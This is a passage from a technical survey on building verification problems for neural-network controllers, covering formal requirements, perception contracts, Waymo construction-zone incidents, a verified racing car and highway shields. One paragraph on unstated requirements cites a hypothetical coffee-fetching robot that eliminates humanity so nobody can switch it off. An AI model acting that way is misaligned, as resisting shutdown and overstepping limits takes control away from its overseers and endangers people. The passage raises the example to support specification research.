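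Many tools also calculate the margin by which a run meets a formula. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from walls and get within 0.5 metres of the door. If it comes no closer than 0.35 metres to a wall and gets within 0.1 metres of the door, its margins are 0.05 and 0.4 metres, and the run's score is the smaller of the two. Falsification tools look for runs with low scores. The score is less suitable for choosing between good runs, because undesirable paths can still score best, as Grover pointed out in a talk summarised by Jansen and colleagues.

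### Why nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian

All these formulas use quantities such as distance and speed. A requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to use pixels, which raises the same problem as describing every sonar image of a pipe. It would have to accept images of a child 40 metres away, a man behind an umbrella and a pair of legs below a van door, but reject an image of a pedestrian on a poster. Anyone who could write such a condition could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

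The difficulty affects certification as well as research. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) notes that two of the car industry's main safety standards assume complete and well-defined requirements, but that translating a goal such as "classify objects" into pixel-level behaviour "remains a major open issue".

An early workaround, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), was to train a second network on examples to recognise images that meet the missing condition, such as showing a road that bends to the right. A tool then checks whether any image that the second network accepts can lead to a dangerous output. The proof depends on the explicit assumption that the second network generalises perfectly, so the problem remains unsolved for that network.

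Requiring high accuracy is also not enough. The usual measures are precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. *EPSM* (2025) points out that a system can score high on both and still make errors that cause severe accidents. For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred has a recall of 99 per cent whether the missed pedestrian is on a distant pavement or in front of the car.

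### Deriving what perception must deliver

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest stating the requirement for the whole system rather than for the learned component. For example, a vehicle must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. The designer can then work out what the learned component has to do for the system to meet that requirement.

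For example, a car that approaches a stopped obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. It decides whether to brake every 0.1 seconds, which is every metre. As soon as the perception system estimates that the obstacle is less than 15 metres away, the car brakes until it stops. The last decision that leaves enough room to stop comes when the true distance is at least 10 metres but less than 11. The car is safe if the estimate at that decision is below 15 metres, so the perception system can overestimate the distance by almost 4 metres then and by any amount earlier. *Safe AI* (2022) gives a general formula for requirements of this kind, but presents it as an initial idea that still needs testing on demanding real systems.

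In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automated the derivation for Boeing's TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The team divided position and heading into three ranges each, modelled the aircraft and its controller as a state machine, and let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates lead to them. This produced the weakest sufficient requirement, meaning that in the model a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it meets the requirement.

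The derived requirement is easy to read. For example, if the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees further right, only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible estimates produce one. The requirement therefore allows the network to wrongly place the aircraft near the centre line if it correctly reports that the nose points right, or to wrongly report that the nose is straight if it gets the position right.

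The network gets both position and heading right in only about 31 per cent of images from that state, but with this tolerance its answer is acceptable in about 74 per cent. That is still not enough, because the remaining quarter of its answers would take the aircraft past one of its limits. Both percentages are based on the team's measured error rates and assume, as their model does, that errors in position and heading are independent.

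Păsăreanu and her co-authors consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the derived requirement, because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. They suggest using the requirement to test or train the network, or to monitor it at runtime. A monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to enforce a stricter version based only on the estimates. The probability that the network violates this version approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they tried.

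Miao and colleagues test the approach on the car-following system, with two standard networks that detect vehicles and lane markings. They define a perception contract, which assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. The contract must permit every estimate the networks output, but only estimates that keep the car safe. Their software takes an estimate, uses the contract to work out which true states could have produced it, and controls the car as if the most dangerous of them were real. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the networks output only permitted estimates.

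Miao and colleagues then simulated 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception. With the networks, the nine runs in clear weather were safe and all 45 in fog and rain were unsafe. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe. Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to estimates outside the contract, which they had learned from data and which covered 91.2 per cent of new observations.

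The derivation therefore succeeds, at least on these small examples, and replaces a question about pixels that cannot be answered with a precise one about errors. The claim that the network's errors stay within the derived limits remains unproved. A designer can separate this claim from the safety proof by making the limits an assumption of the instance. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a suitable form, in which the system perceives the true surroundings plus an error. The error may be a bounded bias, measurement noise or a random jump. Entrants prove that the car is safe for all permitted errors, and the designer reports how often the real network's errors exceed the limits on recorded images.

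### Requirements stated as accident rates

The public and regulators are more likely to ask how often a vehicle crashes than whether it satisfies a formula. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours when driving on major highways in daylight. To show this by driving alone, suppose that accidents occur independently at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of having none in *T* hours is then *e*^(−*λT*). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *λ*, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

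*T* ≥ −ln 0.05 / *λ* = 3.0 / *λ*

With *λ* at one per million hours, the car has to drive for about 3 million hours without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving 12 hours a day would take almost seven years to do this. A single accident would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Even a car with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3 million hours without an accident.

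Leahy and colleagues object that such a test would also put unverified cars on the road for years. They recommend refining the requirement into separate ones for the sensors, actuators and control system, which engineers can check sooner. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the car's lane once in every 1,000 hours. The requirement then allows the car to hit it in one of every 1,000 encounters. The designer could allow the perception system to report the vehicle too late in one encounter out of 1,000, and require the controller to stop the car whenever the report comes in time. About 3,000 staged encounters without a late report would support the first requirement with 95 per cent confidence, and a verification tool could prove that the controller meets the second.

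The refinement depends on the accuracy of its assumed figures. If stopped vehicles are ten times as common as assumed, the accidents will be too. The example also assigns the whole permitted rate to one kind of accident, leaving none for the others. Leahy and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to check whether a refinement is correct and complete.

### Operating conditions as assumptions

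The words "on major highways in daylight" are part of the requirement and state the operating conditions, the circumstances in which the system is meant to work. The driving industry's definition of these conditions covers the environment, geography, time of day, and whether certain kinds of traffic or road features are present.

In an instance, the conditions become assumptions, and it is better to require that the car be safe until the conditions first fail. Suppose *a* means that the road's coefficient of friction is at least 0.6 and *s* means that the car is in a safe state. The formula "if *G*[0, 60] *a*, then *G*[0, 60] *s*" is too weak. If the car crashes after ten seconds on a dry road and the road freezes after 50 seconds, the run still satisfies the formula, because *a* did not hold for the whole minute. The conditions also shouldn't depend on the robot's own behaviour. If one of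 them is that the robot stays on paved ground, a robot that drives onto the grass no longer has to meet its requirements.

Some conditions are easy to check from outside the car. Waymo shows the operating area of its driverless cars in Northern California as a shaded map, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an enlarged version on 21 November 2025. But roadworks can close part of the area overnight, and the car then has to detect the closure.

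On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the state department that imposed the ban blames "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which continued after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents in May. Another Waymo car had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break.

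A designer could exclude such cases by assuming that the road has no closures. The proof would then be valid but would not apply to any of these incidents. Alternatively, the designer could include closures in the model and require the car to recognise them and stay out. Suppose a car travels at 29 metres per second, takes 2 seconds to recognise a closure sign and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 198 metres to stop, which again leads to a derived requirement that the perception system be able to start recognising the sign from at least that distance.

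Sometimes another party can supply the information. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen earlier incidents in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Those zones were planned in advance, so in principle the cars could have been sent their locations. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials responding to a public safety issue can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. A designer who models notices of such zones should also state how late they may arrive.

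### When the conditions no longer hold

The requirement should also say what the system must do once it is outside its operating conditions. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer possible. The construction incidents illustrate the need for it. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, describes the fault behind the earlier recall as software that may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving. A second requirement could limit the damage when the first one fails, for instance

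*G*[0, 60] (if the car is in a closure, then *F*[0, 5] (*v* ≤ 2))

so that the car slows to 2 metres per second or less within five seconds of entering. Entrants would have to prove this from states inside the closure, which a proof of the first requirement never reaches. The designer therefore has to provide a separate starting set and make sure that the equations of motion still hold there. If the car has left its conditions because the road is icy, a model with a coefficient of friction of at least 0.6 is no use.

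### Requirements that conflict

Two sensible requirements can be impossible to meet together. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars entered the closed zones either because they failed to detect the signs or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second could happen if, for example, a planner adds 1 penalty point for entering a closure and 20 points for each metre by which the car comes too close to another vehicle. A path that stays out of the closure but passes 10 centimetres too close to a vehicle gets 2 penalty points, and a path through the closure gets 1, so the planner chooses the path through the closure.

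Ranking closures strictly above clearance would avoid this, but it would also make the car hit another vehicle to avoid clipping an empty closure, so collisions would need a higher rank than either. At the 2024 seminar described by Jansen and colleagues, a working group led by Kretinsky asked when requirements should have a strict order and when the system should trade them off. It also asked which requirements engineers should fix in advance, which the robot should learn from its user, and which should form a legally binding set for a certification authority to check.

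The group was equally concerned with requirements that nobody states. A robot told to fetch coffee might eliminate humanity so that nobody can switch it off first, because no one has said that the off switch matters more than the coffee. A robot sent to look for an empty lecture hall is also supposed to report what it finds, even if nobody tells it to. If a robot is on its way to ask Nick whether he is ready for lunch and meets him deep in conversation in the corridor, whether it should interrupt depends on the context.

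Ranked requirements are harder to verify than single ones. To show that a car broke a lower-ranked requirement only when it had to, an entrant must prove that no available action would have satisfied both that requirement and the higher-ranked one. The proof must cover every command the controller could have given. For a first version of a problem, it is probably better to choose starting states from which the car can meet all the requirements at once, and to add a few conflicts as separate instances.

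### Legal and social requirements

Some laws are easy to write as formulas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The corresponding requirement is that a car stopped for a bus keeps its speed at zero until the lights are off and the arm is in. This takes only a short formula, but detecting the lights is difficult.

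Social expectations rarely have such clear limits. Leahy and colleagues point out that it is very hard to write down what people find obviously reasonable, and that existing specification languages may be unable to express some of it. They call for standard ways to turn ethical, legal and social expectations into requirements that engineers can verify. Until those exist, a designer can use a measurable substitute, such as requiring that a delivery robot never block a doorway for more than five seconds. The designer should explain how they chose the five-second limit, because an entrant's proof shows only that the robot obeys the substitute.

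### Checking the requirement before publishing it

A designer can find many badly written requirements by testing them on controllers that are obviously wrong. If a tool still proves the requirement after the designer replaces the trained network with random commands, the requirement may be trivially true. Its assumptions may contradict each other, so that no run satisfies them all, or the time limit may be too short for anything to go wrong. In the camera-based braking problem, this check would have shown that about 38 per cent of starting states are safe whatever the network does.

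The designer should then simulate the real controller from the middle and the corners of the starting set. If the first run breaks the requirement, entrants can refute it without a verification tool. The limits may be wrong, as they probably were for the competition's airplane, which can start on the edge of its safe region. If the limits are right, the designer can shrink the starting set until failures become hard to find.

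The last check is whether a controller that does nothing useful would meet the requirements. In the earlier braking example, a network that always reports an obstacle one metre ahead stops the car at once and meets the derived requirement. Miao and colleagues guarded against such solutions by asking that their correction interfere as little as possible, and found that the rescued runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception. A deadline is easier to verify than minimal interference. A corridor robot that starts in the middle and never moves satisfies *G*[0, 60] (*w* ≥ 0.3) but fails the deadline, *F*[0, 60] (*g* ≤ 0.5).

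## Two problems built end to end: a racing car and a highway driver

Two published problems show how the choices of robot, sensor model and requirement affect one another. In one, researchers verified the steering network of a small racing car and then drove the car down a real hallway. The other is a simulated highway driver, which the ABZ conference organisers set in 2025 as a challenge open to anyone.

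### A racing car with a laser scanner

In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) built a problem around the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Until then, researchers had tried closed-loop verification mainly on networks that received a few exact numbers, such as position and speed. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a network that steers from raw laser measurements, because networks are most useful when the input is large.

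The car drives through empty hallways that form a square, so every turn is a 90-degree right turn. The throttle is constant and brings the car to about 2.4 metres per second, a small fraction of the 40 miles per hour it can reach. The network sets only the steering angle *δ*, up to 15 degrees either way. The model has four state variables: two for the position, the speed *v* and the heading. The heading changes by

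*v* tan(*δ*) / 0.45

radians per second, where 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres. At full lock, the car therefore drives in a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres.

A steered car does not move exactly in the direction it points, and the angle between the two directions is called the slip angle. Its formula contains an inverse tangent, which most tools at the time could not process, so the team simplified the model further by setting the angle to zero. With the wheels fully turned, the formula gives about 7.6 degrees, but the team saw no significant loss of accuracy from leaving it out.

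The laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to the nearest surface along 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, ten times a second. In a bare hallway, a designer can write down what each ray should measure, which is impossible for a camera. If a wall is *d* metres away and the ray makes an angle *φ* with the shortest line to the wall, the measurement is

*d* / cos *φ*

This formula is exact but hard to analyse when the ray runs almost parallel to the wall. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away and the tool can only bound the car's heading to within one degree. Over that degree, the length of a ray pointing straight at the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre, while a ray 80 degrees off grows from 4.3 to 4.8 metres.

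Corners cause a different difficulty because a ray that passes close to one may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities separately. The cases multiply when several rays do this, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks on 21 rays and four more on 41 or 61 rays. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and was trained with one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG or its more stable successor TD3. Training rewarded every step without a crash and penalized sharp steering except in turns, because the team expected smooth steering to be easier to verify. The team avoided convolutional networks, which learn better from large inputs but were too hard for the tools to verify.

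The car starts within a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of a hallway. It must stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. If it starts from rest, it covers about 15 metres in that time, which takes it around one corner and roughly halfway down the next hallway.

### How many rays a proof could cover

The team used Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system and combines it with the models of the car and scanner. A second tool, Flow*, then analyses the result using Taylor models. The team could not express the scanner model in any of the other tools available. They split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and used 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres when the proof failed.

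Verisig proved that seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays were safe. Each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, so a complete proof needed roughly 40 to 115 hours of processing, although the pieces could run in parallel. On four of the other five networks, Verisig did not finish within ten hours, even for the smallest pieces, and it crashed on the fifth.

With 41 rays and the smaller network, verifying a piece took 3.3 hours on average. Two of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover 4 millimetres of the starting range. Ivanov and colleagues describe the limit as about 40 rays and about 250 neurons, but the tool could not handle both at once. It failed on the larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61. Even 41 rays are less than 4 per cent of a full scan.

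Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time. The rest went on analysing the car and, above all, the scanner. Tools have become much faster since 2020, but the 2026 competition used exact inputs, so its results do not show whether the tools could handle a full scan.

### Driving down the real hallway

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in its model or simulator and in the world. To measure it, Ivanov and colleagues ran each of the 12 networks with 21 rays ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Reflective surfaces can deflect a laser ray away from the scanner, which then reports open space where there is a wall. The team therefore covered most of these surfaces, and later repeated the runs with them uncovered. The table groups the networks by verification result.

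| Networks | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained with TD3 | Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two trained with DDPG | Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four trained with DDPG | Did not finish | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| One trained with TD3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, about 91 per cent of all runs were safe, which suggests that the scanner model is accurate when nothing reflects. The proved networks were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the others in 90 per cent, so the results do not show that a proof helps to pick out the safer networks. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving under these conditions.

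With the surfaces uncovered, a proof could be misleading. One network that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs, while one that it could not prove safe crashed in only two. The width of the pieces was more informative. A network that needs narrow pieces is sensitive to small changes in its input, and the two proved networks of this kind did worst. However, both were trained with DDPG, and all the networks proved safe with wide pieces were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could explain the difference just as well.

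The physical test was also easier to pass than the requirement. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, but the requirement was to stay at least 0.3 metres away, so some of the runs counted as safe may have broken it. To compare a proof with the real robot fairly, a designer should record the quantity in the requirement, in this case the distance to the wall.

Ivanov and colleagues then reproduced the laser faults in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. The two DDPG networks they tried were safe in 24 and 51 per cent of simulated runs, and in none and four of ten real runs. The two TD3 networks were safe in 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs, and each was safe in nine of ten real runs. This is good evidence that missing rays caused most of the crashes. The team tried to train a network that could tolerate missing rays but failed with both algorithms.

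A designer who reused the problem could add the faults to the sensor model, for example by letting any five of the 21 rays report the maximum range of 5 metres. There are 20,349 ways to choose five rays from 21, and the choice could change at every scan, so a tool could not check the combinations one by one. The requirement might also become false for every network, since a car that receives no echo from the wall ahead may be unable to detect that it needs to turn. Starting with one missing ray and adding more as separate instances would make sense.

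### The highway problem and its simulator

The ABZ organisers gave entrants a specification written by Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk, an existing open-source simulator called highway-env, and trained agents. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes the set-up in detail. The agent controls one car, called the ego car, and must never collide with another. All cars drive in the same direction, and the number of lanes is fixed. At regular intervals the agent receives the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest cars within 200 metres ahead. It then chooses to speed up, slow down, do nothing or change lanes. Other cars can change what they are doing between its decisions.

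The highway problem has a single-lane version and a multi-lane version. For each, the organisers supplied an ordinary agent, trained to drive fast without crashing, and an adversarial agent, rewarded for collisions. The adversarial agent is useful because it gives every entrant a controller that is certainly unsafe.

The specification also suggests the safe-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving policy behind the straight-road problem of 2018. Bombarda and colleagues noticed that this distance can be longer than the agent's view, even with an instant response. For example, a car that travels at 40 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 267 metres to stop behind a stationary car, but the agent first receives the stationary car's position at 200 metres. An entrant who wants a proof has to exclude such cases from the starting conditions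 and show that they can't arise later.

### Shields and other answers

The 2025 volume of *Rigorous State-Based Methods* contains five answers. Several rely on a safety layer, or safety shield, that can override the agent.

The shield built by Bombarda and colleagues is a short list of rules in a formal modelling language. The simplest slows the car whenever the gap to the car ahead is below the safe distance. Another speeds it up when the gap is comfortably larger. They tested the shield with the organisers' agents in runs of up to 100 simulated seconds. The agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without a shield and once in 800 runs with one.

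Most of this improvement comes from the adversarial agents, which crashed in all 200 of their unshielded runs. The ordinary agents crashed in ten of 200, all on the highway with several lanes. The one crash with a shield happened because the agent receives data on only the four nearest cars ahead. These were all in other lanes, so the car directly in front was missing from the data until the ego car had overtaken one of them. A shield cannot keep a safe distance from a car missing from its input. Bombarda and colleagues found no crashes when the agent made two decisions a second instead of one, though they accept that rare failures may remain.

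A very cautious version of the shield always kept the car far enough back to be safe if it were travelling at top speed and the car ahead were stationary. With this shield, the ordinary agent travelled about 80 metres in 100 seconds on one lane, compared with 970 metres without a shield. The shield switched off once no car was in view, and the agent then slowed to a stop. Adding the rule for speeding up increased the distance to 1.44 kilometres, but the shield then changed 40 per cent of the agent's decisions, so it is hard to call the result learned driving.

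Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the shield follows its rules, for example that it outputs "slower" whenever the gap is too small. They did not prove that slowing down at that point prevents a crash. Many shields lack this second proof, which is the more difficult one.

*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent keep more control. The agent ranks its possible actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that passes a check against a formal model of the traffic. The check runs at every decision and looks ahead only as far as the next one, which keeps it fast. To pass, an action must keep the time to collision at two seconds or more. The time to collision is the gap between vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing.

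On its own, this rule permits tailgating. Two cars 5 metres apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision. If the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared for one second, the gap shrinks to 2.5 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision drops to half a second. A check that looks one decision ahead could reject an action that might lead to this situation, but it could accept an action after which every later choice is unsafe. Tran and colleagues report that their shield prevented collisions in simulation and only slightly reduced the distance travelled.

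Another answer, *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025), studies how far the car's behaviour changes when something disturbs it, using statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many simulated runs. The fourth answer expresses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in a process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts act at the same time.

### Proving that a car never hits the one ahead

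The fifth answer, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), comes closest to a full solution. The paper proves that a car on a single lane can avoid collisions for a trip of any length, and then uses the proof to examine trained networks.

They worked in differential dynamic logic, a language for exact statements about programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. Its central kind of statement, written [*α*]*φ*, means that *φ* is true after every possible run of the program *α*. In KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, people write the proof and the software checks every step.

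The program describes the ego car and one other car, and repeats a loop:

1. The other car chooses any acceleration within its physical limits.
2. The ego car chooses an acceleration too, unless it last did so less than *T* seconds ago, in which case it may skip its turn.
3. Both cars move according to their equations of motion until the next event.

The loop may repeat any number of times, and neither car has to act at regular intervals. The ego car's maximum braking rate may also vary, but it is always at least *b*, while the other car may brake at up to *B*.

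A computer cannot check infinitely many repetitions one after another, so the proof uses an invariant. This is a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every pass of the loop, and rules out a collision. When the ego car is behind, the invariant at each decision amounts to

*x*ₑ + *L* ≤ *x*ₒ and *x*ₑ + *v*ₑ²/2*b* + *L* < *x*ₒ + *v*ₒ²/2*B*

Here *x*ₑ and *x*ₒ are the positions of the ego car and the other car, *v*ₑ and *v*ₒ are their speeds, and *L* is the length of a car. The first part means the cars are not touching now. The second means they would still not touch if both braked to a stop, even if the other car had better brakes.

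The invariant also determines which actions are safe. In the straight-road example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, *b* and *B* are 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and the controller decides at least once a second. The invariant then requires a gap of more than 56 metres between the bumpers, and braking is always safe with that gap. Keeping the same speed until the next decision is safe only if the gap is more than 86 metres, because the car may travel 30 metres before it can brake. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires more than 103 metres, the same distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives.

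Prebet and colleagues also proved the case where the other car approaches the ego car from behind. The ego car must then be able to accelerate away in time. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about three minutes, not counting the time spent finding the invariants and writing the proofs.

The KeYmaera X proof answers a simpler case of the first question that Roohi and colleagues posed in 2018, whether cars that follow the rules can collide. There are only two cars, and the ego car always acts on up-to-date positions. The proof treats the car ahead and the car behind separately, so it does not cover an ego car between the two, where one rule could require braking and the other acceleration.

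### From the proof to the network

The proof applies to any controller that takes only safe actions, so the next step is to check whether a particular network does. A method called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. In the example above, the formula is true for "accelerate" at a gap of 110 metres and false at 90. Prebet and colleagues used the formula in three ways.

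As a runtime monitor, it checks each action the network chooses, and the car brakes if the action fails. As a shield, it picks the network's highest-ranked action that passes, so the car might hold its speed where the monitor would have made it brake. Neither use requires knowing how the network works.

Developers can also use the formula to verify the network before deploying it. A tool called NCubeV searches for any state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses an action that fails the formula. If there is none, the network is safe for a trip of any length. Although this open-loop check covers only one decision at a time, it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the invariant already accounts for the motion between decisions. Small errors therefore don't build up over many steps the way they do in reachability analysis. However, the method requires someone to find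 an invariant, and the formula contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot process.

### Where the simulator and the specification disagreed

Before they could apply any of this, Prebet and colleagues found that the organisers' agents did not have the actions in the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. As configured in the simulator, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up.

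The team therefore switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained their own network. Their results do not apply to the supplied agents, which Bombarda and colleagues had used, so the two answers can't be compared. The discovery also weakens the proof about the other team's shield, because an output of "slower" does not guarantee that the car brakes at once.

NCubeV took 3.6 hours to analyse the new network with one car ahead, and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network chooses an unsafe action. Prebet and colleagues ran the simulator from examples in these regions. They found 538 crashes when the car ahead drove normally, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop.

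In a separate test of 1,000 runs, each run started from a state that satisfied the invariant, and the car ahead braked hard. The network's car crashed in 996 runs with the network alone and in none with the monitor or the shield added.

Much of this failure comes from the simulator. Its other cars follow a standard model of traffic flow and rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond when they do. The simulator also starts its runs from a narrow range of situations and always gives the ego car full braking power, although the specification allows less. Prebet and colleagues call the mismatch between specification and simulator a model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the sim-to-real gap.

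They then trained a second network under harsher conditions. Four in five training runs started from states that satisfied the invariant, and at each decision every other car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop. To make verification easier, they cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons and fixed the braking rate at 5 metres per second squared. This network did not crash in 1,000 test runs behind braking cars.

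NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time allowing for up to four other cars. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. This is consistent with a thousand runs without a crash, which show with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for starting states drawn in the same way. NCubeV searches for unsafe states however unlikely they are. The figures do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because the two checks covered different numbers of cars.

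Some crashes that seemed to refute the proof were caused by the simulator's arithmetic. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the ego car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could from the start. The simulator moves the cars in small time steps and treats their speed as constant within each one, so a braking car travels slightly too far. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 90 metres. With ten steps a second it takes 91.5 metres, and with 100 steps it takes 90.15. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

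Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They treated the specification as correct, but acknowledge that in other projects the error could be in the model. A designer can avoid most of this confusion by testing the simulator against the specification before publishing either. The test could apply each action in a range of states, check the resulting acceleration, and then repeat some runs with a tenth of the step size. The configuration options are also worth checking, because in highway-env a user who supplies a list of accelerations where the program expects a minimum and a maximum gets the wrong actions and no error message.

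### What each problem leaves out

| | Racing car | Highway driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 21 to 61 laser distances out of 1,081 | Exact positions and speeds of nearby cars |
| Network | Two layers of 64 or 128 neurons that set a steering angle | Supplied agents, or new ones as small as two layers of 16 neurons, that choose from a few actions |
| Surroundings | Empty hallways with right-angle turns | A straight road with other cars, in one or more lanes |
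| Requirement | Stay 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds | Never collide, on a trip of any length |
| Hardware | 240 runs with a real car | None |
| What researchers learned | Missing laser rays can make a proved network crash | A network can pass 1,000 simulated runs and still have thousands of unsafe states |

The racing car has a realistic sensor, but its hallway contains no people or obstacles. If 41 rays are spread evenly over the 230 degrees that the team used, neighbouring rays are half a metre apart at a distance of 5 metres, so a chair leg could easily fall between them. So few rays are enough partly because the hallway is empty. The constant throttle also prevents the car from slowing down when the measurements look wrong, which an engineer would probably want it to do.

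The highway problem includes traffic but not perception. The agent receives exact numbers, and the only sensing limit that matters is the number of cars in view, which caused the only crash with a shield. The proofs of safety for unlimited trips cover a single lane, although much of highway driving is deciding when to change lanes. Nobody has measurements from a real car to compare with the model, so the sim-to-real gap is unknown. However, more than one group has produced solutions to the highway problem, and an entrant found the faults in the simulator, whereas Ivanov and colleagues designed, trained and verified the racing car themselves.

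An invariant like the one in the highway proof might extend the racing car's verification beyond seven seconds. Every corner of the square track is the same, so a tool would only have to show that the car leaves each corner in a state from which it can safely take the next. Ivanov and colleagues suggested using the structure of the hallways to avoid verifying long runs. The set of starting states would have to change, because the car now enters the first hallway more slowly than it would enter the others. The proof would cover any number of laps, but it would still assume that the laser rays return to the sensor.

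## Setting the difficulty without losing realism

The proofs about the racing car needed an empty hallway, and those about the highway driver needed exact positions for the other cars. Most designers have to accept simplifications like these, because they want a problem to be both tractable and representative. A problem is tractable if at least one existing method can settle some of its instances within a stated time and memory budget. It is representative if success on it is evidence about deployed systems. Cameras, crowds and long missions make deployed systems hard to trust, but they also make proofs computationally demanding, so the quickest way to make a problem tractable is to leave them out.

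A designer can make a challenge problem easier without losing much realism. Some of the hardest features of existing problems add little realism, so a designer can remove those first. A designer can also simplify a model in ways that keep a safety proof valid for the full system.

### What a designer can vary

Most of the difficulty comes from seven settings.

| Setting | Why a higher setting costs more | What a lower setting may leave out |
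|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | Splitting each of *n* variables into *k* ranges gives *k*ⁿ pieces | Motions such as tilting or skidding |
| Network size | The tool has more neurons to approximate | Jobs that no simple rule could do |
| Sensor inputs | The proof needs a sensor model and usually a larger network | Mistakes in perception |
| Number of control steps | Errors build up from one step to the next | Slow drift, and anything that happens late in a mission |
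| Width of the starting set | The network and plant are harder to approximate over a wide set | Most of the situations in which the robot might start |
| Disturbances | Every step adds new possibilities | Wind, slopes, worn parts and other people's choices |
| Shape of the requirement | Curved limits and small goals need more precise sets | Rules that engineers would really impose |

The settings also affect one another. If a tool's computed set grows by an unnecessary 1 per cent at each step, it is about 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500. The competition's pole-on-a-cart problem combines 500 steps with a very small goal. The cart may start anywhere in a range of 20 centimetres, and after eight seconds it must stay within a millimetre of the middle of the rail. A goal of one centimetre would be much easier to prove, and few real carts would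 need anything tighter.

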